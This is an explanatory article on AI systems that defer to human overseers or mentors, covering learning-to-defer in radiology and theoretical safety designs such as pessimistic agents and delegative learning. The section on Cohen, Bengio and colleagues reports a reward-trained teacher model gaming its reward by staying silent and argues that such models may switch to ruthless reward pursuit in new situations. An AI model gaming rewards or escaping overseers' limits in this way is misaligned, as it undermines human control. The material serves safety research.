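# Fallible human overseers as a weak point in AI designs that defer to humans

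## How does an AI decide to hand a decision to a human?

Many AI systems make some decisions themselves and pass the rest to a human overseer, meaning any person the system hands decisions to or asks for approval. Designers must decide when the AI should act alone and when it should hand over. Machine learning researchers have studied how a model can divide cases between itself and a human specialist, for instance in medicine or content moderation. AI safety researchers have studied agents that ask a trusted person for guidance before doing something irreversible. In both fields, how well the arrangement works depends partly on the overseer.

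Chest X-rays offer a simple case. They make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging, and a large share of them show nothing wrong. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that examines each image and issues the report without a radiologist if it finds no abnormality. All other images go to a radiologist as before. The developer Oxipit holds the first European conformity mark for a product of this type, but UK rules forbid its use there because a human must still sign every report.

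The more cautiously the software is set, the more images it sends to the radiologist. In studies that tuned such software to miss almost no disease, it flagged more than 99% of abnormal images (its sensitivity) but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones (its specificity). The remaining normal images also went to the radiologist.

A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tried a similar division of labour on 41,469 breast-screening exams from 2003 to 2018. According to *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the model decided whether to recall a woman only when it was confident in its prediction, and two radiologists read the exam otherwise. Radiology Business' *‘Hybrid’ AI reading strategy cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by nearly 40%* reports that this cut radiologists' work by about 38%, with no change in recalls or in cancers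 found. Exams were sent to the radiologists based only on the model's certainty, without considering how well radiologists read the exams that the model found difficult.

### The rule for deferring to an expert

A case that is hard for the model may be even harder for the human. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates this with a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The model does badly on melanomas without pigment, so it passes every suspected case of this kind to a doctor. If the doctor does even worse on these, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should hand the doctor more cases than its own uncertainty would suggest.

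Madras and colleagues named their method "learning to defer". It trains a model both to predict and to decide which cases to pass to an expert, which can be a human or another system. They treat the expert as a fixed black box that the designer cannot retrain. The expert may have information that the model lacks, but may also be biased or inconsistent.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the system into two functions, which it learns from past cases that record both the expert's answer and the true one. The classifier looks at a case, *x*, and names the most likely answer. The rejector looks at the same case and decides whether the classifier or the expert will answer. (Its name comes from older work on "rejection", in which a model may decline to answer but nobody models what happens next.)

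Such a system can go wrong on a case in only two ways. If the classifier answers, the chance of an error is one minus the highest class probability, that is, the probability of the most likely answer. If the expert answers, it is one minus the expert's chance of being right on a case like this. To make as few errors as possible overall, the rejector should pick the smaller of the two for each case, which gives the ideal rule:

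*Defer when P(expert is right | x) ≥ the highest P(answer | x).*

Suppose the model gives its best answer for an X-ray a probability of 0.80, and the radiologist is right on 85% of such images. Deferring lowers the chance of error from 20% to 15%, avoiding 50 errors per 1,000 images, so the rejector sends the image to the radiologist. If the radiologist were right on only 72% of such images, the model's output would be the same, but the model should answer. Deferring would raise the chance of error from 20% to 28%, adding 80 errors per 1,000 images.

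An AI with a fixed threshold, such as "defer whenever confidence is below 0.90", would send the image to the radiologist both times. Madras and colleagues proved that the older rejection approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the expert does equally well on every input, for instance by never being wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a penalty for using the expert's time. If each referral carries a penalty equal to 0.06 of an error, even the radiologist who is right 85% of the time is no longer worth consulting in this example, because 0.15 plus 0.06 is more than the AI's 0.20 chance of error.

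An AI deciding whether to hand over a case should consider the expert's accuracy on that type of case, which can differ a good deal from the expert's average. For one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a typical human annotator from labels that crowdworkers had given to small photographs. This annotator was right 95.2% of the time overall, but 91.0% of the time on cats and 97.8% on horses. So, roughly speaking, a model should label a picture itself if it assigns a 93% probability to the picture being a cat, but hand the picture to the annotator if it assigns the same probability to a horse.

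The ideal rule uses true probabilities, which no designer has. A working system has to estimate both sides of the comparison, and it will send cases to the wrong decision-maker if the model is overconfident or the record of the expert's performance is out of date. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe one such system, CoDoC, on behalf of a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model that scores each image from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). It learns at which scores clinicians did better than the model by using past cases, typically a few hundred. Each case includes the model's score, the clinician's reading and whether disease was present, as established by a biopsy or later follow-up. CoDoC then accepts the model's verdict when the score is very low or very high and passes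 cases with scores in between to a clinician.

On a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% compared with commonly used clinical workflows, without missing any true positives. But the test used only historic data, in which clinicians had read the images before CoDoC existed, so it cannot show how people would read images in a clinic where the system chose their cases.

### Agents that ask before they act

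Each action that a self-driving car or a surgical robot takes changes the situation it faces next, whereas a wrong answer about one X-ray does not change the next X-ray. The car or robot follows a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. Most learning methods with formal guarantees find a good policy by trying, in effect, every possible behaviour and keeping what works.

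Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that this approach only makes sense if the agent can recover from every error. A catastrophe is a harm that no later good conduct can repair, such as a car crash, which driving well afterwards does not undo. A trap is a state that permanently destroys long-term value once the agent enters it.

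Plaut and colleagues explain the difficulty with an example they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions and knows nothing about either. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the agent takes the wrong one, it will learn that the other was better, but it cannot go back. Caution does not help, because the agent has to take one of the two and they look the same beforehand. Without some further assumption, no learning method can guarantee a high reward.

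One such assumption is that the agent can consult a mentor, which is a human or a trusted policy. A query is one request to the mentor, who then chooses the action or shows what they would do. In the example, a single query is enough as long as the mentor knows which action is the good one, because the agent copies the mentor's choice and never has to ask again.

Theorists measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much worse it does than a benchmark. The benchmark is usually the best possible policy, but Plaut and colleagues use the mentor. Suppose the high reward is 1 per step, the low reward is 0, and the mentor and the agent each run for 1,000 steps from the same starting point. If the mentor ends up in Heaven and the agent in Hell, the agent's regret is 999, because their rewards differ on every step after the first.

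The definition needs care. Some earlier work compared the agent with the benchmark only in situations the agent had itself reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly from then on, because every action available there is equally bad.

### Measuring the expert, trusting the mentor

Learning to defer compares the model's accuracy with the expert's, which the designer estimates from cases where the truth is known. Most mentor designs include no such estimate and treat the mentor as both the benchmark and the safe fallback. The agent of Plaut and colleagues asks for help when its situation is too unlike those it has already asked about, regardless of how accurate the mentor is, and then does what the mentor would do. According to Plaut and colleagues, a 2019 design by Vanessa Kosoy requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Michael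 Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent, which judges each policy by its worst expected result among the world-models it finds plausible, also relies on a mentor for help.

Plaut and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the agent will come to do nearly as well as its mentor, whatever the mentor's quality. So if the mentor in the two-action example chooses Hell and the agent follows, the agent's regret is zero and the theorem holds.

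Their agent would also have no way of noticing, because it never observes rewards and its only feedback is the mentor's answers, whereas the developers of CoDoC could check a clinician's reading against a biopsy. This is partly because X-rays are numerous and the truth about many of them emerges later. A designer cannot let a few hundred catastrophes happen to estimate how often a mentor prevents them, which is a fair argument for assuming the mentor is competent. But people can fall short of that assumption in at least four ways: through error, change over time, their reaction to the AI, and absence.

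Learning to defer was designed to handle human error. Madras and colleagues tested their method with three simulated decision-makers: an accurate one who ignored fairness, a strongly biased one, and an inconsistent one who was less accurate overall than the model despite having extra information. In these tests, deferring models still improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system. However, the simulated decision-makers' weaknesses followed fixed patterns, which a model can learn from data. The rejector has no basis for predicting errors that follow no pattern or have never appeared in the record.

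A person's accuracy also changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, call this expert drift and give the example of a radiologist who tires over a shift of ten hours or more and perhaps recovers for a while after lunch. They say that most earlier work on learning to defer assumes an expert's accuracy stays the same. The same radiologist may be right on 85% of a certain type of image at nine in the morning and 72% at noon, and a rejector that uses her daily average will send her images that the model should have kept.

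The AI can alter the human's performance. If software removes the normal chest X-rays, radiologists are left with the complex and subtle ones, which Nash and colleagues expect could increase their fatigue and risk of error. Radiologists also stay confident in calling an image normal by seeing normal images regularly, and without them their threshold for what counts as abnormal may shift. Nash and colleagues raise these as concerns and report no measurements of them. They suggest several remedies, including putting a random selection of normal images back on the radiologists' lists. If they are right, accuracy figures collected before a hospital installed the software may not hold afterwards.

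Finally, a human may not be available. Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30%, projected to reach 40% by 2028. An estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, points out that the classical formulations assume a fixed set of experts, although doctors may be reachable only at certain times. For an X-ray, the result is usually a delay, which can be serious when the patient has cancer. An agent that must act at once cannot wait for an answer, so in the two-action example it would have to guess.

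## What does a pessimistic agent need from its mentor?

Designers can't program an AI to avoid every bad outcome by listing them, because nobody can write a complete list for a complicated environment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that doesn't need such a list. The agent avoids causing any kind of event that has never happened before, and it defers to a mentor when every available action might end in disaster. The design is a mathematical idealisation that a computer could run only in very simple settings.

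### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world works. Given the history so far and the agent's next action, each model assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. The agent gives each model a weight, which is the probability it assigns to that model being the true one. After every step, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight toward the models that predicted well.

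To choose an action, the agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, the pessimism level. It scores every possible policy by how well the policy would do in the worst of these models, and follows the policy with the best score:

*Choose the policy π that maximises the minimum of V(π, ν) over all models ν in the top set.*

V(π, ν) is the reward the agent expects if it follows π from now on in world ν. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

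Suppose a delivery robot can take a familiar route or an untried shortcut, and has only four world-models.

| World-model | Weight | Value of familiar route | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both routes are clear | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B: the familiar route is congested | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C: the shortcut ends in a canal | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D: both routes end in disaster | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

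An ordinary agent would average over all four models and take the shortcut, which has an expected value of 0.81 against about 0.55 for the familiar route. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers A, B and C, whose weights add up to 0.97. The shortcut's worst case is 0 and the familiar route's is 0.5, so the robot takes the familiar route. With β at 0.85, it would consider only A and B, and would take the shortcut. With β at 0.98, it would also consider D, and both routes would have a worst case of 0.

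### When the agent asks

An agent this cautious would seldom try anything new, so it could miss better methods the mentor already knows. To avoid this, the agent also keeps a set of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It updates their weights only when the mentor acts.

At each step the agent picks one mentor-model and one world-model at random, with likelier models having a higher chance. It works out the value *X* of behaving like that mentor in that world. It compares *X* with *Y*, the worst-case value of its own best policy, after adding some random positive noise *Z* to *Y*. It asks the mentor to choose the action if

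*X > Y + Z, or Y = 0.*

In the robot's case with β at 0.95, *Y* is 0.5. Suppose *Z* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, an example from Cohen and Hutter. If the robot picks world A and a mentor-model that takes the shortcut, *X* is 0.9, and the robot has a 20% chance of asking. If it picks a mentor-model that dawdles and earns only 0.3, it does not ask.

The first clause accounts for the mentor's quality, at least as the agent models it, but the second has no term for the mentor. With β at 0.98, the robot hands over whether its record shows the mentor driving well or badly. A rejector in learning to defer would check whether the expert is likely to do better on this kind of case, but this agent hands over because it cannot rule out the worst outcome for any of its own actions. The agent's safety guarantee depends on this second clause.

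### What Cohen and Hutter proved

In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero. Both results hold with probability 1, but they are limits and don't show how many steps or queries the agent needs first.

A pessimistic agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails at every step by flipping a fair coin. The reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so the mentor averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however close β is to 1.

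Their main safety result is the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. Let *E* be an event that has not happened yet, such as an explosion at a plant. The theorem concerns the probability that, over its whole lifetime, the agent never takes the action that makes *E* happen for the first time. That probability is at least

*1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).*

Here μ is the true world-model, *w*(μ) is its initial weight, and the constant *c_E* depends on the event. If *E* happens, it is because the mentor chose the action that caused it. Designers do not have to describe *E*, or even be able to recognise it when it happens. But some program must be able to detect *E* from the history of actions, observations and rewards, within time and memory limits that the designers set when they choose the collection of world-models.

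The proof relies on a single hypothesis, a world μ_E that behaves exactly like the true world μ until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, μ and μ_E give identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights from its initial value, *c_E*.

If μ_E is in the agent's top set, any policy that causes *E* has a worst case of zero. If another policy has a worst case above zero, the agent prefers it. Otherwise *Y* is 0 and the agent asks the mentor. The agent itself does not cause *E* in either case.

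β must also be high enough to keep μ_E in the top set. Suppose the true world starts with a weight of 0.1 and *c_E* is 0.01, so μ_E starts with a weight of 0.001. For a 99% guarantee, (1 − β)/0.001 can be at most 0.01, so β must be at least 0.99999. A β of 0.9999 gives only a 90% guarantee, and a β of 0.999 gives none.

The agent needs the extra nines in β because chance observations can make the true model look worse than it is, and μ_E then loses weight along with it. With β at 0.99999, μ_E is sure to stay in the top set as long as its weight is above 0.00001, a hundredth of its starting weight. By Doob's inequality, the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100.

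Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first *N* actions so that the agent puts more weight on the true world by the time it starts choosing actions itself. If this raised *w*(μ) from 0.1 to 0.9 in the example, a β of 0.99991 would be enough. But designers cannot calculate the β they need, because it depends on which world is true and on an event that nobody has described. They can only set β very high and accept that the agent may ask for help for a long time.

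### A mentor who never causes the catastrophe

The theorems assume little about the mentor. The mentor must answer whenever the agent asks, and its policy must belong to the countable collection of mentor-models the agent starts with. That collection can be infinite and could include every policy a computer program can carry out. The policy may be partly random and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The theorems do not require the mentor to be good at the task.

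To use the theorems for safety, people must also trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe, an assumption Cohen and Hutter state openly. If the mentor causes it when the agent defers to it, the precedent theorem still holds, because it limits only what the agent does. The guarantee for the whole system therefore depends on both a mathematical result about the agent and a judgement about a person.

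Cohen and Hutter argue that this is still a smaller demand than other designs make. In some earlier proposals, a human watches the AI and steps in when it is about to do something dangerous. They warn that "a mentor may not recognize action sequences which lead to critical failure", even if the mentor could be trusted never to stumble into one alone. For example, a plant engineer might never set forty valves in the one order that causes an explosion, because there are so many possible orders and she has no reason to try that one. If an AI proposed that order one valve at a time, she might approve every step.

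This is a good reason to have the mentor choose actions rather than veto them. However, an engineer's safe record comes mostly from situations she knows, where she can avoid an explosion by keeping to her usual routine. The pessimistic agent hands over when its own models cannot rule out disaster. Some of those situations will be new to the engineer too, and she may have no routine to follow.

The mentor's habits also limit what the agent can do. If a program can check, within the same limits, whether the mentor would ever take a given action, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action the mentor would never take. Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to do better than a human mentor at most tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations support with 99% confidence, and an agent with β at 0.99 could use those patterns. They argue this informally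 and prove it only for the coin-flipping mentor.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

A simpler way to stay close to a trusted person is to copy them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same pessimism to imitation. Its imitator has a collection of mentor-models and tries to act as the mentor would. It has no world-models and no reward to maximise.

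At each step, the imitator keeps the mentor-models that are still plausible. A model qualifies if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every likelier model. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If the models assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the mentor.

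Suppose two models remain. Under one, the mentor turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Under the other, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability of 0.3. If both models gave 0.7 and 0.3, it would never ask.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. She chooses the features partly at random, to suit the variety each client likes. Clients leave the agency if they become confident that the recommendations no longer match their taste. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. Clients wanted a recommendation on three-eighths of the 32,768 steps. The imitator consulted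 the employee about 487 times on average across 20 runs, or on roughly 4% of requests, and no client ever left. In this test, the imitator's models included the true description of the employee, and she never made a mistake about what a client wanted.

The imitator queries less often over time, but it may never stop. Cohen and colleagues proved that the sum of the cubed query probabilities over all time steps has a finite expected value. A query probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this, and the imitator would still make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and more after that.

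They also proved that the true mentor-model remains among the plausible ones for the imitator's whole lifetime with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is that model's starting weight. If *w* is 0.1 and α is 0.001, that probability is at least 99%. As long as the true model remains among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, so it never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

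The guarantee is much weaker for mistakes that the mentor makes only occasionally. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event the mentor would be very unlikely to cause remains unlikely when the imitator takes over, but their limit on its probability shrinks extremely slowly as the mentor's chance of causing it falls. With the same values of *w* and α, two possible actions and a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the limit is below 100% only if the mentor's chance of causing the event is less than one in a number with over 200,000 digits. The theorem therefore gives no protection at any realistic human error rate. This may reflect the method of proof more than the imitator, since Cohen and colleagues say they do not know whether better bounds are possible.

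That last theorem also requires the mentor to behave the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. A pilot would have to respond the same way after an hour of flying as after an hour of watching an autopilot. All of the results also require the true mentor to be among the imitator's models. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

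### Keeping a reward-seeking AI close to people

Developers of language models often train a model to predict human text and then train it further to earn reward. To stop the second stage from producing strange behaviour, they limit how far the model can move from the original predictor, which they call the base policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average amount of evidence an observer would gain from the new policy's behaviour that it is not the base policy.

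Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the base policy is only a prediction of what trusted people would do, so an agent that stays close to it may still do things those people would not.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor, which considers every computable model of the people it imitates and gives more weight to models with shorter programs. In a situation that has never occurred before, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward while staying within a modest KL distance of this predictor. That distance depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the new situation. It does not depend on how careful the people are, and more training data hardly helps, because new simple situations keep turning up.

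The proof uses a hypothesis much like μ_E. For every model of the trusted people, there is another that behaves identically until some new event and then pursues reward ruthlessly. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits of program, the second model has about a millionth of the first one's weight. The predictor must therefore assign about that much probability to ruthless behaviour after the event. An AI trained for reward can switch to that behaviour with a one-off penalty of about 20 bits and almost no further penalty, however long it continues. A small weight on a bad hypothesis gives the pessimistic agent a reason to hold back, but here it limits the penalty for bad behaviour.

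To look for this effect, Cohen and colleagues trained an AI to play a teacher in a text conversation. The base policy was Mixtral, an openly available language model, which also played the student. The teacher earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The teacher's KL budget for the whole conversation was fixed at either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits).

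The trained teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence from the teacher tended to produce empty replies. The teachers used most of their budget at the start to establish the silence, and needed little more to continue it. With a budget of 10 nats, a teacher can adopt behaviour that the base policy would show in about 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student in this way. In comparisons of transcripts, another language model, GPT-3.5, rated the untrained base policy above the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time.

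The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that training for reward can push a predictor into simple behaviour that few people would show, with only a small KL penalty. But Mixtral is not an ideal predictor, and the behaviour that emerged, a teacher staying silent, is not catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure they predict.

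Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor with the pessimistic imitator. Because that imitator almost certainly never gives an action more probability than the mentor would, a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its KL divergence from the mentor. A limit on divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the trusted people it imitates. They sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

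When the plausible mentor-models differ so much that no policy fits within the budget, the AI should ask a human. People therefore supply the behaviour that the AI must stay close to, and they take over when that behaviour gives too little guidance. Cohen and colleagues require them to be trustworthy only about the particular outcomes that designers want to avoid. The researchers could not test the remedy, because nobody knows how to build a practical version of the pessimistic imitator.

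### Several mentors and a simpler rule

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic agent and lets it consult several mentors. The new agent averages over all its world-models instead of picking out the worst. It is cautious because, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1, it also considers a very large penalty, −*L*, possible. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose.

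The agent hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. If *L* is 999, it does this by the time it sees a 0.2% chance of being stuck with the penalty forever, because even a perfect outcome the other 99.8% of the time would leave an expected value of about −1. The agent also hands over control at random times for longer stretches, to learn from what the mentors do.

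Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent is certain never to be the first to cause an event *E* if *L* is large enough, whereas the 2020 theorem gives a probability. The required *L* doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can detect *E*, so it soon becomes enormous as catastrophes get more complicated to describe. They also show how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor, which the 2020 results do not. If the agent runs a thousand times longer, the number of steps on which it is noticeably worse than that mentor grows only about a hundredfold.

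Mentors still have to choose many of the agent's actions. If the agent discounts each later reward by a further 1%, the theorem's schedule has mentors choosing about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth. Humans could hardly keep this up for an agent that acts many times a second, but Ebtekar and Cohen also allow trusted AI policies to serve as mentors.

If the agent's expected value falls too low, any mentor may take over, and for the random stretches it draws a mentor according to fixed probabilities. It doesn't look for the best mentor in either case. The agent eventually performs as well as the best mentor, but the guarantee against *E* ends as soon as any mentor causes *E*. Adding a skilled but reckless mentor could therefore make the agent more capable and less safe.

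Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event, especially since each mentor inherits the results of others' actions. For example, a surgeon may have to finish an operation that they would never have started in the same way. If the agent has already built a successor without the same restrictions, the mentor who takes over from the agent may also be unable to stop the successor.

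## What do agents that ask for help need from their mentor?

A pessimistic agent avoids any action that could be disastrous according to its own models. In other designs, the agent learns which actions are safe by watching what its mentor does. These designs have proven limits on how much the agent loses while it learns and how often it asks for help. Cohen and Hutter do not prove such limits for the pessimistic agent, but the proofs for the other designs require stronger assumptions about how the mentor behaves.

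### Learning what is safe from what the mentor does

Methods that learn by trial and error usually take some actions at random to explore. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent using a sufficiently general method of this kind eventually enters every trap it encounters. An agent can avoid this only if it knows something about its environment before it acts. For any task that people can do, somebody already has this knowledge, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down.

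Kosoy's agent gets the knowledge by delegating. On each round, it either acts itself or lets the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, choose the action. It then sees what the advisor did and what state followed. The advisor must be "ε-sane", which means that in every state the advisor

- takes only actions that do not enter a trap, and
- takes an action that is optimal in the long term with probability greater than ε.

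The number ε can be small. An advisor who takes the best action 2% of the time, and harmless actions otherwise, is ε-sane for an ε of 0.01.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment responds to every action and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The agent then repeats three steps:

1. At the start of each interval of a fixed length, it picks a hypothesis at random, with likelier ones having a higher chance, and plans the best policy for that hypothesis.
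2. Before each action, it checks the action against every hypothesis still on its list. If any of them gives the advisor no chance of ever taking this action, the agent delegates.
3. After each round, it updates the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule and discards any that fall below a small cutoff.

The cutoff allows the agent to take calculated risks. Without it, a single far-fetched hypothesis could make the agent delegate indefinitely.

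Suppose a spacecraft's computer can run an engine at medium power, which earns 0.5 per step, or at high power, which earns 1. Two hypotheses remain, each 50% likely. Under the first, high power is safe and the advisor uses it 10% of the time. Under the second, high power can burn out the engine and the advisor never uses it.

Whenever the agent follows the first hypothesis, it would choose high power, but the second hypothesis makes it delegate to the advisor. If the advisor then chooses high power, the second hypothesis must be false, and the agent can use high power on every later step. If the advisor keeps choosing medium power, the first hypothesis becomes less likely. With a cutoff of 1%, the agent discards the first hypothesis after 44 such choices in a row.

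If high power is safe, the advisor earns 0.55 per step on average, while the agent soon earns 1. The agent can surpass its advisor because it relies on the advisor only to find out which actions are safe, and works out for itself which safe action is best. Kosoy's extreme case is a row of slot machines, where no choice does lasting harm. An advisor who picks machines at random is ε-sane there if ε is less than one divided by the number of machines, and the agent still learns which machine pays best.

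The second condition ensures that the advisor chooses the best action often enough for the agent to learn from it. If the advisor in the example used high power only 1% of the time, the agent would need to see 458 medium choices in a row, instead of 44, to discard the first hypothesis.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not against the advisor. The agent's horizon is roughly the number of future steps it takes into account. Total regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of the horizon, and the number of delegations grows at most as the 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on regret becomes 1,000 times higher and the limit on delegations only 10 times higher. Both limits also rise as the number of hypotheses grows and as ε shrinks.

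### How demanding is sanity?

An ε-sane advisor may perform poorly but never makes a fatal mistake. Every hypothesis the agent considers must also describe an ε-sane advisor, so no evidence could lead the agent to conclude that its advisor is reckless. In the spacecraft example, if the advisor carelessly used high power even once, the agent would conclude that high power is safe.

Sanity can even require an advisor to act at once. Suppose a damaged fuel line has a 1% chance of exploding every minute until someone shuts a valve. Waiting a minute then lowers the long-term value by 1%, which a sane advisor never does under Kosoy's definition. An advisor who sometimes checks the manual first would not be sane, even if she always shuts the valve in the end.

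Designers could relax the definition by judging actions against what the advisor believes, so that she only has to avoid those she thinks are traps. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate her beliefs are.

Kosoy had already weakened the requirements once. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes an earlier result that required the optimal action to be the one the advisor was most likely to take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Kosoy's work in *New paper* (2019) and said that the models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". One is that the number of states is finite, so a patient agent could eventually ask about all of them.

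### Small risks that add up

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) allow infinitely many situations and a mentor of any quality. In each round, their agent observes an input describing its current situation, then either acts or asks the mentor for help. Each action's payoff is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe if none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all the rounds gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

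An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 rounds. Most learning theory only requires the average loss per round to shrink towards zero, which doesn't rule out such a high overall risk. Plaut and colleagues instead require the agent's regret to approach zero as runs get longer, where regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's.

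The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. The mentor follows a fixed policy, always taking the same action for the same input.

To learn anything about situations it has not asked about, the agent needs local generalisation, the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If π is the mentor's policy and μ the payoff, then for any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

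*|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × the distance between x and x′.*

The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do in situation *x* and copying what the mentor did in situation *x′*. The constant *L* limits how quickly this difference grows as the situations become less similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. The two spots probably indicate similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped abruptly at 3 mm, a good description would have to treat these two X-rays as very different.

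Local generalisation also requires the mentor to be consistent across similar cases. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy for one spot but, through an oversight, dismisses another that looks almost the same and is just as dangerous. An agent that copied the second decision in the first case could miss a cancer, so the assumption fails unless *L* is very large. A consistently mediocre mentor can still satisfy the assumption, but isolated mistakes make similarity between cases a poor guide to which decisions are safe to copy.

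### Why a perfect mentor may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that local generalisation alone does not make the agent safe. If the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in the worst case the agent's regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Safety therefore requires either constant supervision or a further assumption.

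In their proof, a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and the agent has two possible actions. The proof divides this range into many small sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies from section to section with no pattern, so a query in one section gives the agent no information about the next. The mentor always takes the safe action.

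Suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds. The risky action never has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it will be wrong in about half of them. By the end, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is roughly 1 in 75,000.

To get around this, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy to match every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one.

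A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning they don't cluster too heavily around particular situations. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough even if an adversary chooses the inputs freely, but this is a stricter condition, and even the braking rules fail it. Plaut and colleagues show that similar guarantees are possible for some classes without a finite Littlestone dimension, but have not settled whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against such an adversary.

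These assumptions are standard in learning theory but harder to accept when the mentor is human. A driver would have to follow one exact rule from the class, and the agent would have to know the class in advance.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. On randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. On the other rounds, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and checks the action that policy recommends. The agent takes that action if the mentor has already taken it in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor.

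For example, a self-driving car's learned policy might recommend overtaking a lorry. If the mentor once overtook in almost the same conditions, the car overtakes. The mentor might not have overtaken this time, but local generalisation limits the extra risk. The weights keep the number of such errors low, and the similarity check keeps each one from being very dangerous.

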